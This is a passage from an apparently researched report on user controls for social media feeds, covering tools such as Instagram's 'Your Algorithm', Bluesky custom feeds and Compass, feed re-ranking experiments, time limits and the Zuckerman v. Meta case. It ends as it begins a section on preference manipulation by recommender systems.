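The newest controls let users state their interests in words. Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" for Reels in the United States on 10 December 2025, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). It summarizes the topics that Instagram infers the user cares about and lets her type in topics she wants to see more or less of. Instagram extended it to Explore in April 2026 and then to the main feed, in English worldwide, according to updates to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025).

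The summary is also a more useful form of disclosure than a general list of main parameters. If Ana finds "political arguments" among her supposed interests, she learns something about her own feed and can correct the entry on the same screen.

The tool does not allow some obvious requests, though. Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reported that they could not ask for fewer advertisements either. Users can therefore change which subjects they see in posts from strangers, but they cannot use the tool to see more posts from friends. Mangalam (2026) described in *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations* how Instagram began testing shortcuts to the tool from the main feed and Reels in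 June 2026. Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that the tests still left out some of users' biggest requests.

Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets users adjust their feeds with written requests. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of. The request changes her feed for three days, and anyone who reposts it gets the same change. The feature launched first in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

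A three-day request suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series, but it is less suitable for a lasting preference. Many people also will not want to announce publicly that they would like to see less about divorce or dieting. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that engaging with many of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. This helps people who asked for more of something, but a request for less gives the user nothing to engage with, so when it expires her ordinary behaviour presumably determines what she sees again.

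TikTok's "Manage Topics" setting has sliders for broad subjects such as sport and travel. Sliders are easier to use than a text box, but they don't let users make requests such as "cooking, but nothing about weight loss". However, Popowski and colleagues found that people tend to leave out much of what they want when they describe a feed in writing.

There is still little independent evidence on these tools. Engadget's reporter added snowboarding to her interests and was surprised by how quickly Reels seemed to adjust, although Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. It is impossible to tell from one person's impression how much of the change came from the request and how much from watching the clips that followed. Researchers could separate the two effects with Kaplan's method. They would copy an account, type "less cooking" into one copy, have both copies behave identically, and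 compare their next few hundred videos.

### Compass

Barua and colleagues built Compass, a browser extension for YouTube's short videos, because people forget to use existing controls and their viewing habits gradually shift the feed away from what they asked for.

Compass, an extension for YouTube, lets a user write down subjects she wants to see more of or avoid. YouTube loads upcoming videos in advance, which gives the extension time to have a language model describe each one from its text and three still images. Compass then compares the description with her preferences. If the match is uncertain, it asks her about the video while she is watching. It also suggests new preferences, for instance when she dislikes a gaming clip after watching several others.

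If fewer than 6 per cent of recent videos match something the user wants, Compass searches for suitable videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, countering the user's real watch time with simulated watch time. It can also insert wanted videos directly into the feed and remove unwanted ones before the user sees them.

In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a reduced version, each for up to five half-hour sessions. The reduced version also filtered out unwanted subjects, and it simulated viewing once when a user added a subject she wanted. After that, users had to open a separate page to revise their preferences or run the simulation again.

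Videos on subjects users wanted made up 49.3 per cent of the feed with Compass and 20.3 per cent with the reduced version. Compass users revised their preferences 11.5 times on average. Among users of the reduced version, one person made one revision, and another forgot the system existed. Compass inserted only 107 videos, about 13 per user, so most of the improvement probably came from the simulated viewing, which ran 21.5 times per person with Compass and 5.9 times with the reduced version.

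The exact percentages mean little because there were so few participants, recruited through personal contacts around a university. The difference in revisions between the groups is more convincing because it is large and has a simple explanation: one group received prompts while browsing, while the other had to remember to leave the feed. It is unknown whether people would still answer the prompts after several months.

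Compass users felt more in control of their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not statistically significant. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted material they saw, but both versions filtered it out automatically, so the comparison could not show how well filtering works. Most of the preferences people wrote were about particular subjects, such as New York restaurants or the history of the Beatles. They rarely asked for a slower pace or for help with compulsive use, although Compass periodically showed them summaries of their viewing.

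## Feeds built by users and third parties

Compass plays videos in a background tab because outsiders cannot directly change YouTube's ranking. In 2020 Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, and several colleagues proposed giving them that ability. Platforms would still host accounts and posts, but other organisations would offer to filter and rank the posts, and each user would choose which organisation to use. The group called this third-party software "middleware".

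The group worried more about political power than about overload. A few companies decide what billions of people see, and handing that decision to governments could be worse, so the group wanted to divide it among competing middleware providers. Middleware could also help Ana, who might like fewer insults and more of her friends' posts. She could switch to another provider's ranking instead of asking the platform to adjust its own.

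### From the public stream to Ana's screen

Bluesky, a short-post network similar to Twitter, has put much of this idea into practice. It had about 40 million users in October 2025, over a million of them active each day (Greenwood and Garg, 2026, *Paper Skygest*). It runs on the AT Protocol, a shared set of rules for identifying accounts and exchanging posts. Condom-Tibau and colleagues explain that open platforms typically separate such rules from the apps, feeds and moderation tools, so outsiders can replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

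Public posts on Bluesky enter a stream called the firehose, which anyone can read. Someone who wants to offer a custom feed sets up a server that reads the stream and stores suitable posts. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky sends the user's account identifier to a program on that server, called a feed generator. The generator returns a ranked list of posts, which Bluesky's app displays the same way it displays its own selection. Users can pin several feeds to a bar in the app and swipe between them.

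Bluesky places no constraints on the list, so the feed's maker controls both which posts are candidates and how they rank. This is enough to fix problems that a chronological feed cannot. One popular feed, "Quiet Posters", favours people who don't post much. A simple rule with that aim would pick posts at random, giving each a chance proportional to $1/r_i$, where $r_i$ is the number of posts its author writes a day. With $n$ followed accounts, the share of the feed that account $i$ can expect is roughly

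$$\text{share}_i = \frac{r_i \times 1/r_i}{\sum_j r_j \times 1/r_j} = \frac{1}{n}$$

Every account gets the same space, so none gains by posting more often. In the earlier example of Ana's 95 friends and five busy accounts, about 47 of the 50 posts she reads would come from friends, compared with 16 in a chronological feed.

### Paper Skygest

Sophie Greenwood and Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech built Paper Skygest, a feed for people who use Bluesky to keep up with research. It filters posts from accounts the user follows and shows those about academic papers, newest first. A post qualifies if it links to a site that hosts papers or contains at least three keywords typical of announcements. The server computes and stores each user's list at regular intervals, so the list is ready when Bluesky requests it.

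The feed opened to the public on 10 March 2025 and spread by word of mouth. Over the next six months, an average of 1,029 people used it each day and 1,614 each week. About half of those who got through the research notices on their first five visits largely stopped using it after the first week. The rest formed a habit, and 16 weeks after their first visit they used the feed only slightly less than in their second week.

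Some users publicly praised Paper Skygest for finding papers they would have missed, and one wrote that politics had taken over their home feed. Paper Skygest therefore seems to help with unwanted material. Its effect on overload is harder to judge, because it gives people a short, relevant list but also one more feed to check, and visit counts don't measure whether they spent less time on other feeds.

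Greenwood and Garg also found that users were about four times as likely to like the post at the top of the feed as one that never rose above fifth place. Since the feed ranks by time, not quality, much of this difference probably comes from position. Outsiders who rank posts gain the same influence over attention that platforms have.

### Designing a feed by interview

Paper Skygest required programming, but tools such as Graze let people build simpler feeds without writing code. Popowski and colleagues argue that a major obstacle remains, which they call the articulation gap. People want custom feeds but don't foresee the choices involved. Someone who asks for light-hearted humour may not have considered how much sarcasm they'll tolerate.

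Their remedy uses a language model to interview the user about what the feed is for, which topics belong in it, and which qualities make a post useful or unwelcome. The model also offers examples the user may not have thought of. The system turns the interview into a written description and uses it to filter and rank real Bluesky posts.

The researchers tested this with 400 people, who all began by describing a feed on their own. They then randomly assigned each person either to the interview or to revising the description alone, with similar instructions. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed from the interview, 29 per cent preferred the one from their first description, and 23 per cent were neutral. Preferences split almost evenly among people who revised alone, so the benefit came from the questioning and not just from a second attempt.

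The interview helped most when people's first descriptions left out their more unusual preferences. Still, just over half of those interviewed did not prefer the new feed, and a preference in an online study is weaker evidence than continued use. Paper Skygest lost about half its audience in a week even though its purpose was clear.

### Re-ranking hostile posts on X

A browser extension can re-rank a feed on X or Facebook without the platform's cooperation, even though neither lets outsiders supply a feed as Bluesky does. The extension intercepts the platform's posts before they appear, has a server score them, and displays them in a new order. Because it mostly has to work with posts the platform has already selected, it can demote a bad post more easily than find a good one.

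Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X during the 2024 US election campaign, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party's supporters and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw before the feeds changed.

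The 1,256 people who completed the study used X normally for three days and then spent a week in one of two parallel experiments. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds were not altered.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to roughly three years of change in American affective polarisation. The margins of error are wide, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The study did not test whether the warming lasted.

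Participants shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness when answering questions in the extension as they scrolled. Anger fell by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4. In the survey after the experiment, there was no significant difference in emotions.

The 2024 preprint reported no significant effect on engagement, but accounts of the published version describe a small effect. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog added that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

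The researchers deliberately reordered posts without deleting them. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the study's leaders, said in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, which mentions concerns about censorship. But participants' exposure to hostile posts fell by 91 per cent, and moving a post far enough down an endless feed is nearly the same as removing it. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience, which is reassuring about the experiment but raises the concern that a platform could make similar changes without users noticing.

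### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They chose three alternative rankers through a competition and added two of their own. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 were in a control group that kept the platforms' usual rankings.

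| Ranker | What it did | People | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | 1,312 | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | 1,400 | Fell by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties | 1,391 | Not significant |
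| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that both Democrats and Republicans would probably value | 1,433 | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on the user's topics from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | 1,444 | Fell by 0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five rankers, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's study, but that figure is for warmth towards opponents alone. The gap in the Challenge narrowed partly because participants cooled towards their own party, so their feelings about opponents must have improved by less than 1.5 degrees.

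The polarisation result is also statistically fragile. The team specified ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankers had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one outcome passing the usual 5 per cent threshold, which the combined polarisation result met. But the estimates for all five rankers are in the same direction, and they agree with the earlier experiment on X. The last survey, in January 2025, drew only 3,739 responses, though dropout rates did not differ between groups.

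Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. A less divisive ranking therefore need not drive users away, which is encouraging for platform owners, but a change of about 20 seconds a day is too small to help someone who loses whole evenings to a feed. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

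In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Ranking Challenge team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. The ranker would then reach phones, where most people use social media. Less polarised users would share less polarising material, and people would have reason to write more constructive posts. This is plausible but untested, and some users might instead learn to phrase insults so that the software misses them.

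### When filtering made people feel worse

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested an extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, in a study of 664 people. Users' symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control groups, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points.

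Hiding a similar proportion of harmless posts at random in one control group had no effect on mental health, so the harm did not come simply from seeing fewer posts. Filtering also made people lonelier. The harm was greater among heavy users of Facebook and X than among heavy users of Reddit, and greater when more of the feed came from ordinary people instead of large accounts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people became less aware of what those around them were arguing about.

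The strict filter hid any post that software predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic, so it removed many posts that most people would have found acceptable. A milder filter might do less damage. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no harm to well-being, but only one of its rankers demoted toxic posts, and it did not hide them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues propose labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers. Leniency towards friends might help Ana, who could otherwise be left wondering why a friend whose angry posts were hidden had gone quiet.

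### What people would choose for themselves

Researchers chose the rankings in all these extension experiments and assigned people to them at random, so the results are evidence of how a different ranking can affect people, but not of which ranking they would pick. Add News was one of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarisation, but it also made the experience worse, so a user free to switch it off might well do so.

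One objection to middleware is that it would let people build their own echo chambers. Milli and colleagues assembled feeds from the tweets people said they wanted. These feeds were less angry and partisan than Twitter's own, but they also showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Middleware could therefore give people calmer feeds that are also more one-sided.

Defenders can reply that platforms' engagement-based rankings already reward hostility, and that less hostile feeds can be enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built three Bluesky feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to use one for eight weeks. A chronological feed and one designed to diversify what people saw both showed users less contentious material than an engagement-based feed, and users had a positive experience with them. This weakens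 the claim that people only enjoy conflict. But participants did not choose their feeds, so the experiment does not settle whether letting people choose would create echo chambers.

A more practical objection is that few people would choose an alternative feed. Popowski and colleagues report that Bluesky has tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. Most of the others probably have small audiences. About a thousand people use Paper Skygest each day, roughly 0.1 per cent of Bluesky's daily users. Even among academics, only about one in 200 uses it in a given week, based on a study cited by Greenwood and Garg that found over 300,000 of them on the platform.

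A specialised feed benefits the people who rely on it, even if there are only a thousand of them. But middleware that people have to search for is unlikely to relieve overload for most users. Bluesky is a favourable place to test demand for custom feeds because it encourages people to pin them. Facebook has not encouraged its users to do this, and many of them may never have thought about who ranks their posts.

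### Friends' data and running costs

A user can agree to let a middleware provider read her own data, but her feed also contains other people's posts. A friend who shares a holiday photo with 40 people has not agreed to share it with a company the user picked. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a quiz app collected data about its users' Facebook friends, showed the danger. Even careful research runs into this problem. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge collected 196 million items that participants saw in their feeds, many presumably written by people who had never heard of the study.

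Bluesky largely avoids the problem because its custom feeds draw on public posts, though a feed's operator still learns who opens it and when. The operators of the Paper Skygest feed use these records for research, tell users so on their first five visits, and let them opt out without losing the feed. On a network with private posts, a provider could run its software on Ana's device or rank only public posts. Ranking only public posts is simpler, but it would leave out the friends' photos that may be her main reason for opening the app.

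The cost of running a feed depends on how it evaluates posts. Matching links and keywords, as Paper Skygest does, takes little computing, while running a language model on every post takes more. Piccardi's participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, so a service with a million similar users would need up to 158 million judgements daily. If all users wanted the same thing, the service could avoid most of these by scoring each post once and reusing the result. Feeds based on personal descriptions allow less reuse, although Popowski and colleagues expect that a smaller, cheaper model could eventually be sufficient.

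Third-party feed providers need revenue. If it comes from advertising, they earn more the longer people scroll, and users have exchanged one engagement-driven company for another. Subscriptions remove that incentive but limit the remedy to people willing to pay for it.

### Whether platforms can block the tools

Bluesky could in principle stop calling outside feed generators. Condom-Tibau and colleagues list other networks built on the same protocol, such as W Social and Mu Social, so feed makers might be able to move their work to one of those, though with a smaller audience. Makers of browser extensions have less protection, because a platform can redesign its pages so that an extension stops working, or threaten to sue. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that Piccardi's team worked without X's permission, but the experiment's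 success does not show that a public tool would be safe to release.

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to settle the legal question before releasing his proposed extension, Unfollow Everything 2.0. It would automatically unfollow all of a Facebook user's friends, groups and Pages, in effect switching off the news feed, and let users donate data to a study of how this affected their behaviour and well-being. According to the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta had threatened to sue a British developer over a similar tool, and Zuckerman feared it would sue him too.

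The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sued Meta on his behalf in May 2024. It relied mainly on Section 230, the American law best known for shielding platforms from liability for what users post. Another clause of that law protects people who provide the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material, and the institute argued that this covers tools that let users control their own feeds. As an alternative, it asked the court to declare that the extension would not violate Facebook's terms or laws against computer misuse.

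The court did not decide those questions. In *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case on 22 November because it was not ripe, meaning the dispute was still too hypothetical to decide. Zuckerman had a design but no working code, and he had not contacted Meta about the tool before suing. He expected his engineers to finish it within six weeks of a favourable ruling. The judge replied that federal courts do not give advisory opinions "to assist investment decisions".

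This means a developer has to build a tool before finding out whether it is legal to release. Corley observed in the order that Zuckerman had offered no legal theory under which merely writing the code would make him liable. He could have built the extension, asked Meta for its position and sued again before giving it to anyone. The burden is financial, because he would have to pay for a tool he might never be able to release.

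The dismissal was without prejudice, so Zuckerman could sue again. The Knight Institute said it looked forward to arguing the Section 230 point later, and the law professor Eric Goldman, in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds*, doubted that the ruling would be the last word. Two years later, in late November 2026, the institute listed the case as concluded, and no new lawsuit has emerged.

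## Use of the controls and their effect on overload

Experiments on re-ranked feeds give every participant the new ranking. Outside an experiment, an optional feed, filter or time limit helps only the people who find it and keep using it. Even then, it may make them feel more in control without reducing the number of posts they see.

### How many people find and use a control

Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, tested how well people knew Facebook's settings in 2019. They gave 75 people a list of 35 settings, 24 real and 11 invented, and asked which existed. The average participant got 23 right, one fewer than they would have got by answering "it exists" every time. On a measure that corrects for guessing, 51 per cent did no better than chance. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident in their answers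 but no more accurate.

The researchers then asked 36 Facebook users to find six settings on their own accounts, such as one that puts a chosen friend's posts first. Everyone struggled with at least one. Ten people who were asked to delete their accounts permanently chose temporary deactivation instead, and eight of them thought it would complete the task.

When the researchers showed people the settings one by one, 33 of 35 changed something, so unwillingness was not the main obstacle, at least for people with a researcher beside them and time set aside. Many of the changes were to advertisement or notification settings rather than the feed, and Facebook's menus have changed since 2019.

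The Behavioural Insights Team's *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds*, written with the British regulator Ofcom, found that only 26 per cent of people say they use the controls that reduce sensitive content in their feeds. Of Gauthier and colleagues' participants on X, 24 per cent already used the chronological feed. These figures do not give a general rate of everyday use, because one concerns a filter and the other a feed that X shows as a tab.

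Even less is known about how long people keep a control. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2020) studied Oxford students who felt that Facebook often distracted them. Of the 49 with usable survey answers, about 14 had tried a tool to limit their use of the site, and only two still had one running. Some settings also lapse without the user noticing. Hsu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who had sorted their Facebook feed by time did not know that it later went back to the ranked version.

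Platforms could answer these questions from their own logs, but there seem to be no public figures on how many people in the EU have switched to a non-profiled feed. The Digital Services Act does not specifically require platforms to report this number. In an August 2025 tender quoted by Fabbri, almost two years after the largest platforms had to start offering a non-profiled feed, the European Commission sought outside help to learn "how often users interact with options to better control their recommendations", including the switch to that feed.

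### From individual users to the whole platform

A simple formula shows how losses at each stage reduce a control's effect across all users:

$$E = f \times u \times k \times e$$

Here $f$ is the share of users who find the control, $u$ the share of those who use it, $k$ the share of those who keep it, and $e$ the average effect on each person who keeps it. The formula ignores any benefit to people who try the control and give it up. All the numbers in this table are invented:

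| Version of a feed switch | Find it | Use it | Keep it | Minutes saved a day per person who keeps it | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in a menu, resets itself | 40% | 25% | 50% | 20 | 1.0 |
| Hidden, but remembers the choice | 40% | 25% | 90% | 20 | 1.8 |
| At the top of the feed, resets itself | 80% | 25% | 50% | 20 | 2.0 |
| At the top, remembers the choice | 80% | 25% | 90% | 20 | 3.6 |

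The changes the Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make correspond to moving from the first row to the last. In this example, they more than triple the average effect, but 82 per cent of users still see no difference because most people who find the switch do not want it or do not bother to use it.

Even 3.6 minutes is probably too high, because the factors are not independent. People who search through menus for a switch tend to want it more than people who notice it only because it has moved. If only 10 per cent of this second group used it, the average would be about 2.5 minutes.

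The effect per person is the hardest factor to measure. A platform might compare people who chose a setting with people who did not, but the two groups differ in other ways. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2022) checked such comparisons against randomised experiments, using several standard methods to adjust for differences between the groups. The comparisons performed poorly every time, and in all cases but one got the direction of the effect wrong. So if a platform announced that users of its non-profiled feed spend more or less time scrolling, that alone would be weak evidence of the feed's effect.

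The average benefit can also be low when a few people benefit a lot. In the first row of the table, 5 per cent of users save 20 minutes a day each. If they are the people with the worst excess use, the switch is well worth having.

### Controls that do nothing

Many studies of feed controls ask people whether they feel in control or like their feed. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that the answers can be misleading. They built an experimental feed with some control settings that worked and others that acted at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had a control, whether or not the control worked. They often blamed themselves when the feed did not do what they expected. The controls on real platforms, by contrast, had little effect on satisfaction, and people tended to improvise by scrolling quickly past what they did not want.

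The fake control had a large effect, about one point on a seven-point scale, but a later experiment did not find an effect that large. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 Americans browse tweets for 60 seconds. Participants had either no control, a slider that filtered tweets by popularity, an identical slider that showed a random selection, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Average satisfaction differed between groups by at most about 0.13 points on the same scale.

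One possible reason is that the 2018 feed displayed only ten tweets at a time, so even a fake slider was useful because moving it brought up new tweets. In the 2025 experiment, people could get more tweets just by scrolling.

Only about 30 per cent of people given a slider or button used it. In smaller follow-up tests, where people browsed their own Twitter feeds, over 60 per cent did. People who used a slider were slightly more satisfied, and the fake slider raised satisfaction about as much as the real one. Hsu and colleagues attribute the gain to users' expectations.

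Fake controls do not always fool people. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. The 2018 result therefore looks like the high end of what a fake control can achieve. But users' reports of feeling more in control still cannot establish that their feeds have changed. The Compass trial is more convincing on this point because Barua and colleagues had logs of the videos users received, as well as users' ratings of their control over the feed, which were about a point higher than the comparison group's.

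### Removing the feed

Some browser extensions hide Facebook's entire news feed but leave messages, groups and events in place. By the strict definition of overload, this is the most complete remedy available, because the posts stop arriving.

Lyngs and colleagues tested two changes to Facebook with 58 students over six weeks. For the first two weeks, software on the students' laptops only recorded how they used Facebook. For the next two weeks, one group had no news feed. A second group had to type in why they were opening Facebook, and a banner reminded them of their answer every few minutes. A third group, the control, got a white background instead of a grey one. Facebook returned to normal for the last two weeks.

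Without the feed, students scrolled 73 per cent less and their average visit shortened from 72 seconds to 56. Their total time on Facebook did not fall significantly. Only 14 students in the group had usable logs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate reduction, but interviews suggest another reason. One student reported still spending a lot of time on the site, messaging people instead of looking through posts.

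The reminders had a larger effect on time spent. Median daily use in that group fell from about 27 minutes to 15, partly because students found the reminders so irritating that they left.

These figures cover laptops only. More than half of the students without a feed said the change had affected how they divided their Facebook use between laptop and phone, as did 86 per cent of those with reminders. Some of the scrolling may have moved to the phone. Several students liked this arrangement because getting out a phone was more deliberate than opening another browser tab.

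Students disagreed about whether removing the feed gave them more control. Its removal kept them from forgetting why they had opened Facebook, but some feared they were missing things. Scores on a questionnaire about overuse fell in all three groups, but the fall was statistically significant only in the control group, whose background was changed to white. Lyngs and colleagues suggest that taking part in the study made everyone think about their use. Without the control group, the researchers might have attributed the improvement to removing the feed, although it also occurred after a change of background colour.

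### Time limits people set for themselves

The best evidence on excess use comes from a control that limits the time people spend on the feed without changing the feed itself. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised trial with about 2,000 American adults in 2020, and their 2026 brief, also called *Digital addiction*, explains more fully what it means for policy. All participants installed an app that recorded their phone use. In one group, the app also let them set a daily limit for each social media app, which took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the study app closed Facebook or Instagram. Depending on the version, participants could extend the limit immediately, after a delay of up to 20 minutes, or not at all.

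Setting a limit was optional, and 89 per cent of the group set one. Over 12 weeks, the group used social media for 22 minutes a day less than people without the feature, a reduction of 16 per cent. The effect did not fade. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which suggests that they were not content with their habits.

Because time spent does not show whether people wanted to spend it, the trial also asked about signs of compulsive use, such as using a phone for longer than intended. Participants with limits reported fewer of these signs. Their overall wellbeing rose by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

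Allcott and colleagues used an economic model of habit and self-control to combine these results with those of a second group, whom they paid to cut down. They estimate that participants would use social media for 48 minutes (31 per cent) less a day if they had no self-control problems. By that estimate, the limits removed a little under half of the excess use. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants, but over 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

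The 89 per cent figure does not predict what people would do with an ordinary settings menu, because the surveys guided participants through choosing limits that matched the use they considered ideal. Before the trial, fewer than a quarter had expressed interest in setting limits. Phones and most large platforms already have similar tools, but people rarely use them, partly because they are deep in the settings. Most of these tools also let users override a limit immediately.

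The guided set-up raised $f \times u$ to 0.89, so the average saving of 22 minutes works out to about 25 minutes for each person who set a limit. If a tool in a settings menu worked equally well but reached only one person in ten (a made-up figure), the average saving would be 2.5 minutes. It might also miss some of the people who need it most, because participants consistently underestimated their future social media use.

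The trial is also dated, because it took place during the pandemic, before short videos filled most feeds. It excluded anyone under 18, and its participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use, although adjusting the sample to resemble the American population increased the estimated excess.

### Has anyone measured overload?

There seems to be no randomised trial that gave people a new feed control and then measured overload itself. Trials published in 2025 and 2026 have measured satisfaction, felt control, alignment with stated preferences, political attitudes and wellbeing. The closest ones to the question divide up as follows:

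| Study | Control | Felt control or satisfaction | Time spent | Excess use | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) | Real and fake settings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hsu and colleagues (2025) | Real and fake popularity sliders | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lyngs and colleagues | Feed removed, or reminders of goals | Yes | Yes, on laptops | Questionnaire on overuse | No |
| Allcott and colleagues | Self-set time limits | No | Yes, on phones | Survey and model | No |
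| Barua and colleagues | Compass, with prompts in the feed | Yes | No | Rating of time well spent | No |

The time effects of chronological feeds do not fill the last column either.

A remedy for excess use can make overload worse. Suppose Ana, with 295 new posts a day in her chronological feed, sets a time limit that cuts her reading from 50 posts to 25. She gets part of her evening back, but 270 posts now go unread instead of 245. She will not mind if she opened the app to relax, but she has fallen further behind if she was trying to keep up with her friends.

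Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues estimated overload from Twitter data alone, so the lack of evidence is not due to any great difficulty in measurement. A trial could randomly assign people a control, count the posts waiting at each visit and the posts they look at, and survey them on whether the amount was too much. A platform could run this trial with data it already has, while outside researchers would need a browser extension or a platform of their own. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) describes user studies of feed controls on a purpose-built short-video platform, with measures including felt control, workload and digital wellbeing. Such a platform is good for comparing designs, but its users don't have years of followed accounts to keep up with there.

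### Whether more settings add to the burden

Controls may themselves overload people, because someone who cannot keep up with her feed has to manage its settings too. In 2018, Hsu and colleagues counted 120 settings on Facebook's desktop site that affected what users saw or how the site worked for them.

Hsu and colleagues' study includes a rough test of the objection, because Facebook was replacing its notification settings page at the time. All 13 participants who saw the old page changed at least one setting, compared with only about 20 per cent of those who saw the new page, which had more settings. People took an average of 73 seconds to find the control for message sounds on the new page and 34 seconds on the old one. The researchers suggest that people examined each setting less carefully when there were more of them.

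That is plausible, but Facebook had also changed the layout and headings, and the researchers did not assign people to pages at random. The new page's initial settings may also have suited more people. The comparison supports the modest claim that adding settings can lead people to use them less, but it does not measure how tired anyone felt.

Defenders of user control can reply that one lasting choice takes almost no effort. If switching to a chronological feed takes three seconds, someone who opens the app ten times a day and has to switch each time spends about three hours a year doing so. If the choice lasts, they spend only three seconds. The Amsterdam court's order against this kind of choice fatigue reduces the burden on users without removing any option.

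This reply is convincing for a switch between two feeds, and mostly convincing for a time limit, but not for word filters or muted accounts, which need upkeep. Prompts inside the feed can spread out that effort, but they interrupt people. Compass users revised a preference 92 times, 73 of them in the feed itself, and rated the system as easy to use as the version without prompts. The Oxford students hated their Facebook reminders, and some typed nonsense to get past them. The difference may be due to timing, since Compass asked about the video on the screen, whereas the reminders interrupted students who had come only to send a message.

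A lasting setting can also stay active after the user's reason for it has gone. Of the Facebook users who went through their settings with Hsu and colleagues, 86 per cent had unfollowed someone, and many did not remember what they had changed. One was surprised to find their mother among the people they had unfollowed. A reminder once or twice a year of which feed, filters and limits are active would be enough for users to catch such mistakes.

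## Transparency and control against manipulation

Someone who checks her settings every year can still be manipulated through the feed she has chosen. The term "manipulation" covers two problems. In preference manipulation, a recommender system changes what its users want because the change raises its score. In gaming, outsiders exploit the ranking to spread their material, for example through a campaign with a few thousand fake accounts.

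Preference manipulation comes from the platform's own software, perhaps without anyone at the company knowing. When outsiders game the feed, the platform is partly a victim, though it may have been careless. A remedy for one problem can be useless against the other, or make it worse.

### How a system can gain by changing tastes

X's published formula scores one post at a time and does not account for how the post might affect Ana's tastes next month. But a platform can also use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over weeks. In this method, software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward. A recommendation can then raise total engagement by making Ana easier to please later.

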